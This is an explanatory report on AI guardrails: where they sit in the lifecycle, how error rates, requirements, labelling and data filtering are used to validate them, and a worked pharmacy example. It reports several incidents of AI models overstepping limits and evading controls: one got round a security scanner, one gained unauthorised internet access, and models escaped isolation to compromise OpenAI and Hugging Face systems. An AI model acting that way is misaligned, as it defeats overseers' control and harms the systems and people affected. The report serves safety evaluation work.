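# Guardrails in AI System Development: What They Are, Where They Sit in the Lifecycle, and How They Are Validated

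## What guardrails are and where they sit in an AI system's lifecycle

A guardrail is a measure built into or around an AI system to keep its behaviour within stated limits. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to decline requests for help with weapons. A bank that puts the same chatbot on its website may add a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it, and a rule that stops the software from moving money without a person's approval. Much of the technical literature uses "safeguard" to mean the same thing.

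Developers need guardrails because they do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. A language model learns from examples, and its developers cannot predict how it will respond to every request, so they add guardrails to limit what it does. Validation, which is usually harder than adding the guardrails, means gathering evidence that they work in the setting where people will use the system.

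### Two senses of the word

Engineers disagree about what counts as a guardrail. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits the term to programmable rules that sit between the user and the model and filter what passes in either direction. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies it to all technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, whether they are fixed at design time or act while the system runs, so a human reviewer also counts. The first definition excludes refusals that a model learns in training, and the second includes things nobody can test, such as a company's ethical commitments. It seems most useful to count anything that has an identifiable place in the system or its operation and an effect that can be checked.

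Government documents often use "guardrail" differently, to mean a rule for organisations. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten voluntary guardrails for every organisation in the AI supply chain, including requirements on transparency and accountability. A companion paper, described in the Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

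Neither set is in force today. In October 2025, the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* cut the ten voluntary guardrails to six practices. The Australian Government's *Why we wrote the standard* now opens with a notice that the National AI Centre's Essential AI Practices have replaced the standard. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute expects Australia, for now, to amend existing laws and issue guidance instead of passing AI-specific legislation. The term "guardrails" is still in use. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reports priorities, including a legal duty of care for AI companies, that followed a speech by the prime minister on "AI policy guardrails".

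A company can comply with every transparency rule and still ship a filter that misses half of what it should catch. This section covers guardrails in the engineering sense, as working parts of a system.

### How a language model becomes a product

Developers train language models in two rounds. In the first, called pretraining, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the material well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not consistently answer or decline questions.

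Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward outputs they like and penalise those they don't (reinforcement learning). They alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Most of a chatbot's behaviour towards users, including its refusals, comes from this stage.

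RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained artefact, from a system, which is the result of integrating that artefact into something larger. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes several models, a chat interface, content processing and web access.

A typical product adds three things around the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the firm, which users normally do not see. Retrieved documents are texts, such as a bank's current fee schedule, that the software looks up and gives to the model along with the question. Tools are programs the model can call to search the web, run code or place an order. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools.

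All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text, with markers showing where each part came from. Developers train the model to give the firm's instructions more weight than a sentence on a web page, but the training is imperfect, and nothing in the format compels the model to follow that priority.

Different companies often train the model and sell the product. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that serve models or applications to end users) and users. A deployer that rents a model usually cannot change how the developer trained it, and the developer cannot know in advance which documents and tools every deployer will attach. Each therefore controls guardrails that the other cannot supply.

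### Three jobs

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists two goals for technical safeguards: preventing misuse, and preventing malfunctions or limiting the damage they cause. The second goal is worth splitting in two, for a total of three, because an agent that works around its restrictions needs quite different tests from a chatbot that quotes the wrong fee.

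Some guardrails are meant to **prevent misuse by people**, such as using the system to commit fraud or build a weapon. Their design starts from a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, with what skill, access and resources, and by what route. Attackers adapt to the guardrails they meet. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker who finds one can get past the guardrails for a whole category of harm.

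Some guardrails are meant to prevent unwanted behaviour by the model itself, which can occur even when the user has no bad intentions. In a case that OpenAI described in 2026, a model working on a long task got round a security scanner through a series of steps that were each acceptable on their own. A guardrail that checked only whether the next action was allowed would probably have missed this. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to look at whole sequences of actions.

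**Keeping a product on task and accurate.** An airline does not want its assistant to promise refunds that the fare rules exclude, or to give tax advice. *LPG* (2026) calls these limits deployment-specific norms and explains why standard tools handle them badly. The usual tool is a guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Most guard models learn one fixed list of harms, which does not include the airline's fare rules. Newer ones read the deployer's written policy each time they judge an exchange, so the firm can change its rules without retraining anything. However, the guard model then has to find the relevant clause in a long document and reason from it correctly. Customers asking about refunds are mostly not attackers, so the ordinary error rate matters more here than resistance to attacks.

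Prompt injection does not fit neatly under any one of the three. It consists of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, to redirect the system. The attacker is not the user, and to the user the model can seem to have misbehaved by itself. Definitions vary, which affects how to read published figures. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to any input designed to circumvent safeguards, and they use this broad definition in reporting that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten tries.

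One component can do all three jobs. For example, an output filter may block a poison recipe, a leaked password and an incorrect refund promise. But evidence that it does one job well is weak evidence about the others, because the cases differ and so do the people who produce them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A guardrail that decides yes or no can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a disallowed case that it lets through, and a false positive is an allowed case that it blocks. The false negative rate is the share of disallowed cases let through, and the false positive rate is the share of allowed cases blocked. If a filter stops 190 of 200 disallowed requests, its false negative rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. If it also stops 30 of 3,000 allowed requests, its false positive rate is 1%. Declining or blocking requests that the policy allows is usually called over-refusal, whether it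 results from a filter or from the model's own training.

A stricter setting generally lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. Either rate alone is nearly useless for judging a filter, because a filter that blocks everything has no false negatives.

Better engineering can reduce both rates together, though not always to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard that runs on a computer can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. This is fairly intuitive, since a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

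A ban on printing sixteen-digit numbers passes this test easily, but a ban on printing computer programs that would run forever fails it, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will run forever. For policies that fail the test, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem therefore means that no vendor can guarantee perfect enforcement of every policy a customer might write. It doesn't show how often errors occur in practice, and many guardrails can still be useful. Most real policies run into a more ordinary problem first, which is that reasonable people disagree about what counts as, for example, financial advice.

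### The lifecycle, stage by stage

There is no internationally agreed way to divide the lifecycle of an AI system, as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* notes. The code uses five phases, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has six, and *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists about fifteen steps. This section uses seven stages, which are enough to show where guardrails go.

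| Stage | Guardrail | Who controls it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Removing hazardous material before pretraining | Model developer | Guarantee that every instance is gone, or separate harmful skills from useful ones |
| Post-training | Learned refusals; learned priority of some instructions over others | Model developer, and anyone able to retrain the weights | Hold against every new jailbreak |
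| System design | System prompt, filters, guard models, limits on tools, approval steps | Deployer; also the developer, for its own products and hosted service | Change what the model underneath has learned |
| Pre-release testing | A rule that release waits until the tests give good enough results | Developer for the model, deployer for the product, sometimes with outside testers | Prove that no failures remain |
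| Release | Staged access, user vetting, hosted access instead of downloadable weights | Whoever releases the model or product | Recall weights once people have copied them |
| Operation | Monitoring, logs, suspended accounts, human override | Deployer and hosting company | Reach copies running on other people's machines |
| Change | Repeat testing after updates | Whoever makes the change, if they tell the others | Cover a change that nobody noticed |

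Data selection is the earliest stage at which developers can add guardrails, but it is an imprecise method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that a model with little exposure to unsafe material has less harmful capability to misuse, even after someone tampers with it. Bengio and colleagues find the evidence promising but uneven. Filtering appears to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It also limits useful capabilities. Coding skill, for example, is valuable to nearly everyone but also useful to attackers, and no filter on the training data will preserve only its beneficial uses.

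At the system design stage, the guardrails a firm can add depend on its access to the model. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts guardrails by when they act: before the input reaches the model, during the model's computation, or after it produces an output. A deployer that rents a closed model over the internet can add guardrails only before and after the computation, which happens on someone else's servers. With agents, a guardrail can also sit between the model's decision and the action, and some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it proceeds.

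Unlike the other rows, pre-release testing mostly measures guardrails. It is itself a guardrail only when a bad result can stop a release. A central method is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the guardrails fail. Red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, which a fixed list of test questions cannot, but if they find no failures, that is only weak evidence that the guardrails work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that bugs often evade detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict what happens in use.

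A developer's control can drop sharply at release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so filters on the developer's servers don't cover those copies, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Some developers have tried to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge before publishing them, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effect. Removing the hazardous material before pretraining seems more durable. The first row of the table therefore matters more for open-weight models, because the guardrails in later rows depend on whoever runs the copy.

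Once a system is in use, the hosting company or deployer can monitor inputs, outputs, the reasoning that some models write before answering, and in some cases the model's internal activity. It can log what it finds, block an answer, suspend an account or hand over to a person. The logs also show which failures the tests missed.

Change is the stage that firms most easily forget. An update to the model, a new tool or a revised system prompt can invalidate an earlier test result. Developers usually check for this with a regression test, which is rerun after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. A re-evaluation trigger is an event or date that obliges a developer to test the guardrails again. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested new risk assessments when a developer fine-tunes a model or gives it access to tools.

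The stages are less separate than the table suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which uses three stages, cautions that such schemes suit systems with fairly clear boundaries between development, validation and deployment, and that agents blur those boundaries. In RAND's chart of security controls, 11 of the 15 control families apply in all four phases.

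OpenAI's recent experience also suggests that capable agents need the guardrails in the "operation" row well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company trains its models without live internet access and monitors all activity by its most capable research models. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of those models from September 20 to October 1, after the monitors caught one exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That model was still in research and had not been released to the public.

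### Testing the model and testing its guardrails

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with its refusals removed, while a guardrail evaluation tests whether the guardrails hold when somebody tries to get past them. The two are easy to confuse because both may put the same dangerous questions to the same model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats them as separate lines of work in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The document also sorts safeguards by whether they protect the system, control access to it or maintain the other protections over time.

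The capability test has to be run with refusals disabled because they hide the capability being measured. A model that declines every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, even if an attacker with a working jailbreak could get correct answers from it. With the guardrails back on, the same questions measure how much of that knowledge a user can extract and how much effort it takes.

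According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many large developers have published frameworks for managing severe risks, and these commonly require a capability evaluation before any mitigation. After mitigation, the developer either analyzes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the guardrails in place, or makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Red teaming often supplies part of the evidence.

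OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, shows how a finding about a model's capabilities can determine how strong its safeguards must be. The company concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. This made Astra the company's first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, so it needed stronger safeguards. The capability result could not establish whether those safeguards would withstand abuse.

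If capability tests underestimate a model, evaluators will require too little of its guardrails, which can then pass their own tests and still be too weak. This is a real risk because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some developers have responded by strengthening safeguards when test results are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did so for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

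Removing guardrails for a test also creates risk. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. By OpenAI's account, the models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A capability evaluation of a strong agent therefore needs guardrails around the test environment that can contain a model whose other guardrails have been removed.

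## Turning a policy into a requirement that can be tested

AI companies usually publish a usage policy listing what customers agree not to do with the product. A customer who breaks it may lose their account, but the breach does not show that the software failed, so nobody can test a guardrail against the policy. A tester needs a requirement that states what the system must do or prevent, precisely enough that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the system met it.

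A hypothetical pharmacy chain has an assistant in its app that answers questions about medicines and can reorder a customer's prescriptions. The assistant runs on a language model that the chain rents from a developer. The chain's policy includes the line "Customers may not use the assistant to obtain controlled medicines dishonestly." Controlled medicines, such as strong opioid painkillers, are medicines that the law restricts because people misuse them.

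The UK AI Security Institute recommends starting by rewording rules for users as requirements for safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The pharmacy's line becomes "The system must prevent customers from using the assistant to obtain controlled medicines dishonestly." Testers can then check whether the system fails to meet the requirement.

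The new sentence is still too loose to test, because the customer might be a bored teenager with five minutes or a criminal group with programmers and six months. Almost any guardrail will stop the teenager, but few will stop the group. The institute therefore advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and state their assumptions. For example, the chain may assume that each person can open only one account because the app checks identity documents. If that check is easy to fool, the chain can't learn much from a test that gave each attacker one account.

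To be complete, the requirement also needs a measure, which is what the testers will count, and a pass mark, which is the result that is good enough. The chain should set both before testing starts, since a firm that picks its pass mark after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one it has already met.

### Five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards

The institute set out its process before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and drew on its own tests of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. There are five steps:

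1. **State the requirements**, with threat actors and assumptions, as above.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** The developer lists and describes everything it intends to use in the deployed system. It need not show every detail to every outside party, because some details are commercially sensitive.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red teaming, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks by other AI systems. The institute wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
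4. **Plan regular reassessment.** People keep finding new jailbreaks, so a safeguard that was strong enough at launch may not be a year later.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute suggests showing it to outside reviewers and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

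The plan in step 2 can draw on three classes of safeguard. *System safeguards* prevent attackers who are already using the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. In the pharmacy's case, these would include the model's learned refusals and a filter on its answers. *Access safeguards* keep attackers from using the system, for example through the identity check and account closures. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two working over time. The pharmacy might pay someone to watch for newly published jailbreaks and update the filter. The process does not cover security against theft of the model itself.

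The classes need different tests, so it helps to keep them separate. A red team that spends a week talking to the assistant will learn a lot about the filter, but not whether a banned customer can open a second account. Maintenance is even harder to test before launch. The natural measure is the time between the first report of a new jailbreak and the fix, but the chain will have few real cases to time until customers are using the product. At release, the evidence for maintenance is mostly a plan and perhaps a rehearsal.

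The institute wrote the process for misuse, but most of it also applies to ordinary errors if the developer replaces the threat actor with a description of normal users and the mistakes they are likely to encounter. The process leaves the developer to judge how good the evidence has to be.

### A measure and a pass mark for each safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets out three steps for each planned deployment. OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could occur, then identifies safeguards that would address each one. For every safeguard, it then chooses a way to measure efficacy and a threshold the safeguard must meet.

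The rule replaced the practice of rerunning capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards switched on. The change log in version 2 calls that practice "flawed" without explaining why. One problem is that a fixed set of exam questions shows whether the model refuses plain requests, which a determined attacker will not make.

An appendix to the framework suggests different measures depending on what the safeguard is supposed to achieve. If OpenAI claims that users cannot get dangerous help from a model, it can measure how often red teams succeed with a given amount of resources. This is better than a success rate alone, because most guardrails eventually fail if the attacker has enough time. If the claim is that monitoring will catch abusers, the company can time how long it takes to fix a new jailbreak, or test whether testers can open a certain number of accounts without being detected.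 If a person has to act on an alert, it can study whether people with the right expertise understand the alert and respond before significant harm occurs.

The appendix gives no pass marks for any of these, and OpenAI describes its contents as illustrative, so outsiders cannot tell from the framework how good a safeguard has to be. The company has since published a few targets. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after OpenAI's monitoring system surfaces concerning activity during research. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are good examples of testable thresholds, but they cover only speed, so a monitor could meet both and still miss most of what it should catch.

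A system can also fail its requirement even if each safeguard passes its own test. Suppose the pharmacy's model declines 90% of disallowed requests and its filter catches 90% of disallowed answers. If the two fail independently, 1% of disallowed requests get through (10% of 10%). If the same odd phrasing defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. The UK institute's process allows for red teaming of individual components and of all the safeguards together. The pharmacy chain needs the combined test to find out whether it has met its requirement, and the component tests to find out what to repair if it hasn't.

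In August 2026, OpenAI said it would develop its Preparedness Framework further to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. It was still applying the framework when it assessed Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

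The two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Evidence gathered for the higher threshold may be of little use for the lower one, so a requirement should state which level of harm it covers.

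### Deciding what counts as a violation

Every pass mark is based on a count, such as the number of harmful answers, so someone has to decide which answers to count. Developers begin with a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as self-harm, fraud or hate speech. People or models then label examples with those categories, and later tests use the labels as the correct answers.

There is no standard taxonomy of violations. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine existing datasets and found that similar violations had different names and that some datasets recorded only "safe" or "unsafe". They aligned the overlapping categories to get 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. About 35% of the unsafe examples still belonged to more than one category.

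These choices affect the scores of guard models. On the combined dataset, LlamaGuard3-8B, a widely used guard model, made the right safe-or-unsafe decision 70% of the time. When it had to name the categories of harm, it scored about 14 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added categories. After further training on the new taxonomy, it made the right safe-or-unsafe decision 88% of the time and its F1 score rose to about 70. Much of the original failure apparently came from a mismatch between the model's original list of harms and the new one, and a buyer who saw only the first F1 score would have thought the model nearly useless.

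Labellers can rarely work from a category name alone. The pharmacy chain might forbid "personal medical advice", but a customer who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets is asking a personal question that the assistant exists to answer. The chain therefore needs a labelling guide that defines each category and settles borderline cases by example. The guide could allow the assistant to repeat the leaflet's warning and suggest asking a pharmacist, but not to tell this customer to take both. An answer such as "Many people take both without any trouble" is harder to label, because it gives no instruction but a customer could easily hear it as permission. The guide might class it as disallowed and explain why, so that labellers treat similar answers the same way.

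To find out whether the guide works, the chain can have two pharmacists label the same 100 answers separately. Suppose they produce these results:

| | Pharmacist B: disallowed | Pharmacist B: allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacist A: disallowed** | 20 | 10 |
| **Pharmacist A: allowed** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, however, even if neither had read the answers. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

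κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each pharmacist marks 30% of answers as disallowed and 70% as allowed. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would both choose "disallowed" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both choose "allowed" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement, so these pharmacists are about halfway between the two.

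The correction matters most when violations are rare, as they are in most products. Suppose instead that each pharmacist marks five answers out of 100 as disallowed, but no answer is marked by both. They still agree on 90 answers, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Despite the 90% agreement, the two pharmacists have no shared idea of what a violation is.

Poor agreement between labelers limits the accuracy a filter can be expected to reach on any test that uses their labels. The first pair of pharmacists disagreed on 20 of 100 answers. As a simple model, suppose they agreed on every clear answer and tossed a coin on the unclear ones. Two coin tosses differ half the time, so 20 disagreements suggest about 40 unclear answers. A filter can predict a coin toss only half the time on average, so even an ideal filter, tested against one pharmacist's labels, would be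 expected to match the 60 clear answers and about 20 of the unclear ones, for an accuracy of 80%. If the chain has set a pass mark of 98%, improving the filter will not be enough to reach it.

Real labellers have consistent habits rather than choosing at random, so a filter trained on one pharmacist's labels can learn those habits and score above the ceiling. But the higher score then reflects that pharmacist's opinions as well as the policy.

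The results from Mo and colleagues show signs of a similar ceiling. After training on the new taxonomy, eight guard models all made the right safe-or-unsafe decision between 87% and 90% of the time, even though the largest was about fifteen times the size of the smallest. Limits in the labels would produce this kind of plateau, but other things might too, including the shared training data. The researchers stress how hard it is to teach a single model many different boundaries.

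Their labelling process also shows how much human work unclear cases can take. Three commercial language models from different companies labelled all 32,460 examples, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the safe-or-unsafe decision and the exact categories. This settled 20,133 examples. Human labellers decided the other 12,327, or 38%, using strict definitions and model examples. The 38% overstates the disagreement about safety itself, since two models could agree that an example was unsafe and differ only on the category. The process would also miss errors that all three models shared, because no person reviewed the labels they agreed on.

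Having an expert settle each dispute gives every example one official label, but it does not by itself make the category clearer. Adding the expert's reasons to the labelling guide lets later labellers and filters follow them. Without those reasons, labels for unclear cases are still close to guesses. A team can also split a vague category into narrower ones, or report results on disputed cases separately so that they do not obscure the results on clear ones.

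### What model specifications and constitutions contribute

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes and uses its Model Spec, which has several features that are useful to testers.

The specification separates hard rules, which neither a deployer nor a user can override, from defaults, which they can. A tester needs to know which kind each rule is. If the pharmacy tells its assistant to discuss only medicines, the assistant is correct to decline to write a poem, but a general chatbot that declined the same request would be over-refusing.

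For grey areas, OpenAI provides lists of considerations to weigh and paired examples of good and bad answers, often for borderline requests. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies a plan and mentions the heavy regulation, while the bad one starts by asking the user to address the ethics of the business. Without the pair, a labeller might well mark the bad answer as suitably careful. OpenAI also says that its staff often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete, which a good labelling guide does on a smaller scale.

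Alongside this account, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible. When a model fails one, the specification helps people tell a bug from intended behaviour. Models never match the specification exactly, because OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what they do, so some failures will be gaps the company already knows about.

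A specification helps more when it settles hard cases. OpenAI intended the February 2025 version of its Model Spec to cover all the reasons for which its models should refuse a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Values may help a model in situations that no rule covers, but a tester cannot score "harm minimisation" without examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious criticism for testing, because labellers rarely disagree about obvious cases.

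A deployer should not expect the developer's specification to cover every requirement. OpenAI's specification describes the model but not other parts of the product, such as monitoring. It also cannot specify which leaflet is current at the pharmacy or who may approve an order. The pharmacy chain has to write those requirements itself.

### Three requirements for the pharmacy assistant

The table below gives one requirement for each of the three jobs that guardrails do. The numbers are invented for illustration.

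| | Misuse | Model error | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Customers may not use the assistant to obtain controlled medicines dishonestly. | The assistant gives accurate information about medicines. | The assistant orders only what the customer wants. |
| **Requirement** | The system must prevent customers from getting usable advice on deceiving a doctor or pharmacist into supplying a controlled medicine. | The system must not contradict a medicine's approved leaflet on dose, interactions or who should avoid it. | The system must not place, change or cancel an order unless the account holder has confirmed the medicine, quantity and address. |
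| **Threat actor or other cause of failure** | An adult customer without technical training who copies jailbreaks from the internet and spends up to eight hours trying. | The model itself. The customer is honest but may misspell a name or leave out a detail. | The model misreads a request, or an outsider plants instructions in a document that the assistant reads. |
| **Assumptions** | Each person has one account. The developer has not changed the model since the test. | The leaflets are correct and current. Customers write in English. | The outsider cannot log in as the customer. The model cannot operate the confirmation screen. |
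| **Measure** | Twenty testers who fit the description try for eight hours each, and two pharmacists judge the answers they obtain. The assistant also answers 2,000 legitimate questions about controlled medicines. | The assistant answers 3,000 questions sampled from the chain's telephone line, all of which the leaflets cover. Two pharmacists label each answer. | Engineers send 10,000 unconfirmed orders directly to the ordering software. They also simulate 1,000 conversations, 300 of them with planted instructions, and compare orders with confirmations. |
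| **Pass mark** | At most one tester gets a usable answer, and the system declines at most 20 of the legitimate questions. | At most 6 answers contradict a leaflet, and the assistant passes at most 150 questions to a pharmacist. | No order goes through without a matching confirmation, and at least 98% of confirmed orders go through correctly. |

Each pass mark has two halves because an assistant that declined every request would satisfy the first half of all three. The misuse requirement is narrower than the policy above it, covering advice on deceiving a professional but not, for example, a customer who reorders medicine from a relative's account. That case needs its own requirement, and one sentence of policy will often need several.

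The first test counts people and hours because attackers adapt. The word "usable" in it is vague, so the labelling guide might define a usable answer as one specific enough that a pharmacist thinks it would improve the attacker's chances, with examples of answers that do and don't qualify. The second test counts ordinary questions because the chain wants to know how often honest customers, who are not looking for failures, will meet one by accident.

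A pass mark of zero would be unrealistic for the first two, since both depend on a language model that can respond in unexpected ways. It is reasonable for the third because the ordering software enforces the rule and can reject any order that lacks a confirmation, whatever the model sends it. This assumes that the model cannot operate the confirmation screen. If the chain later lets the assistant confirm small orders itself, the earlier test result no longer applies to those orders.

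The pass marks should be based on an estimate of harm. Six contradictions in 3,000 answers is a rate of 0.2%, which takes a large sample to measure reliably. If customers ask 50,000 such questions a week, a system that just meets this mark would give about 100 answers a week that contradict a leaflet. The chain should compare this with how often its own staff make mistakes on the telephone, and consider how much harm the mistakes do. It could then keep the overall limit of six but allow no errors on the doses of medicines for which a small overdose is dangerous.

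## Guardrails trained into the model

The pharmacy chain rents its model, so its assistant starts with whatever limits the developer has trained into the weights. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. It can also train the model afterwards to decline certain requests, or to work through a written policy before answering. Unlike filtering, this later training mostly leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. Much of the disagreement about trained guardrails is over how much this difference matters.

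### Leaving material out of pretraining

Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computing power on each one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A keyword search looked for terms connected with biological threats and passed about 92% of the pretraining documents without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then scored the flagged documents and removed those it rated hazardous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the models. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

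They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge without spreading it by using a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this set, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that test the filtered models scored at about chance level. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

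Since attackers can retrain an open-weight model, the researchers also tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The models learned some of the missing biology but still scored well below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles hazardous topics. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as circuit breaking did. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

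In absolute terms, the barrier is still fairly low. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get, since the project that produced their questions and documents cost over $200,000.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous material that someone supplies in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one both alone and with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. An assistant with a search tool could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

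In 2025 the researchers thought this gap mattered less than it might seem, because anyone with a search tool could read the passage without the model's help. The paper's lead author, O'Brien (2026), now worries that the work "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He writes that he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. An attacker who already has the right documents could similarly benefit from a model that can act on them.

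### How far filtering goes

Results from other developers vary widely, partly because the developers measure different things. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data, and its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which scores 25%, shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model's useful abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model barely beat guessing, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with real expertise. The researchers also did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

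The same experiment suggests that test scores can be misleading when validating a filter. When the researchers added the classifier that scored best on their labelled test documents as a second check, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real pretraining data closely enough.

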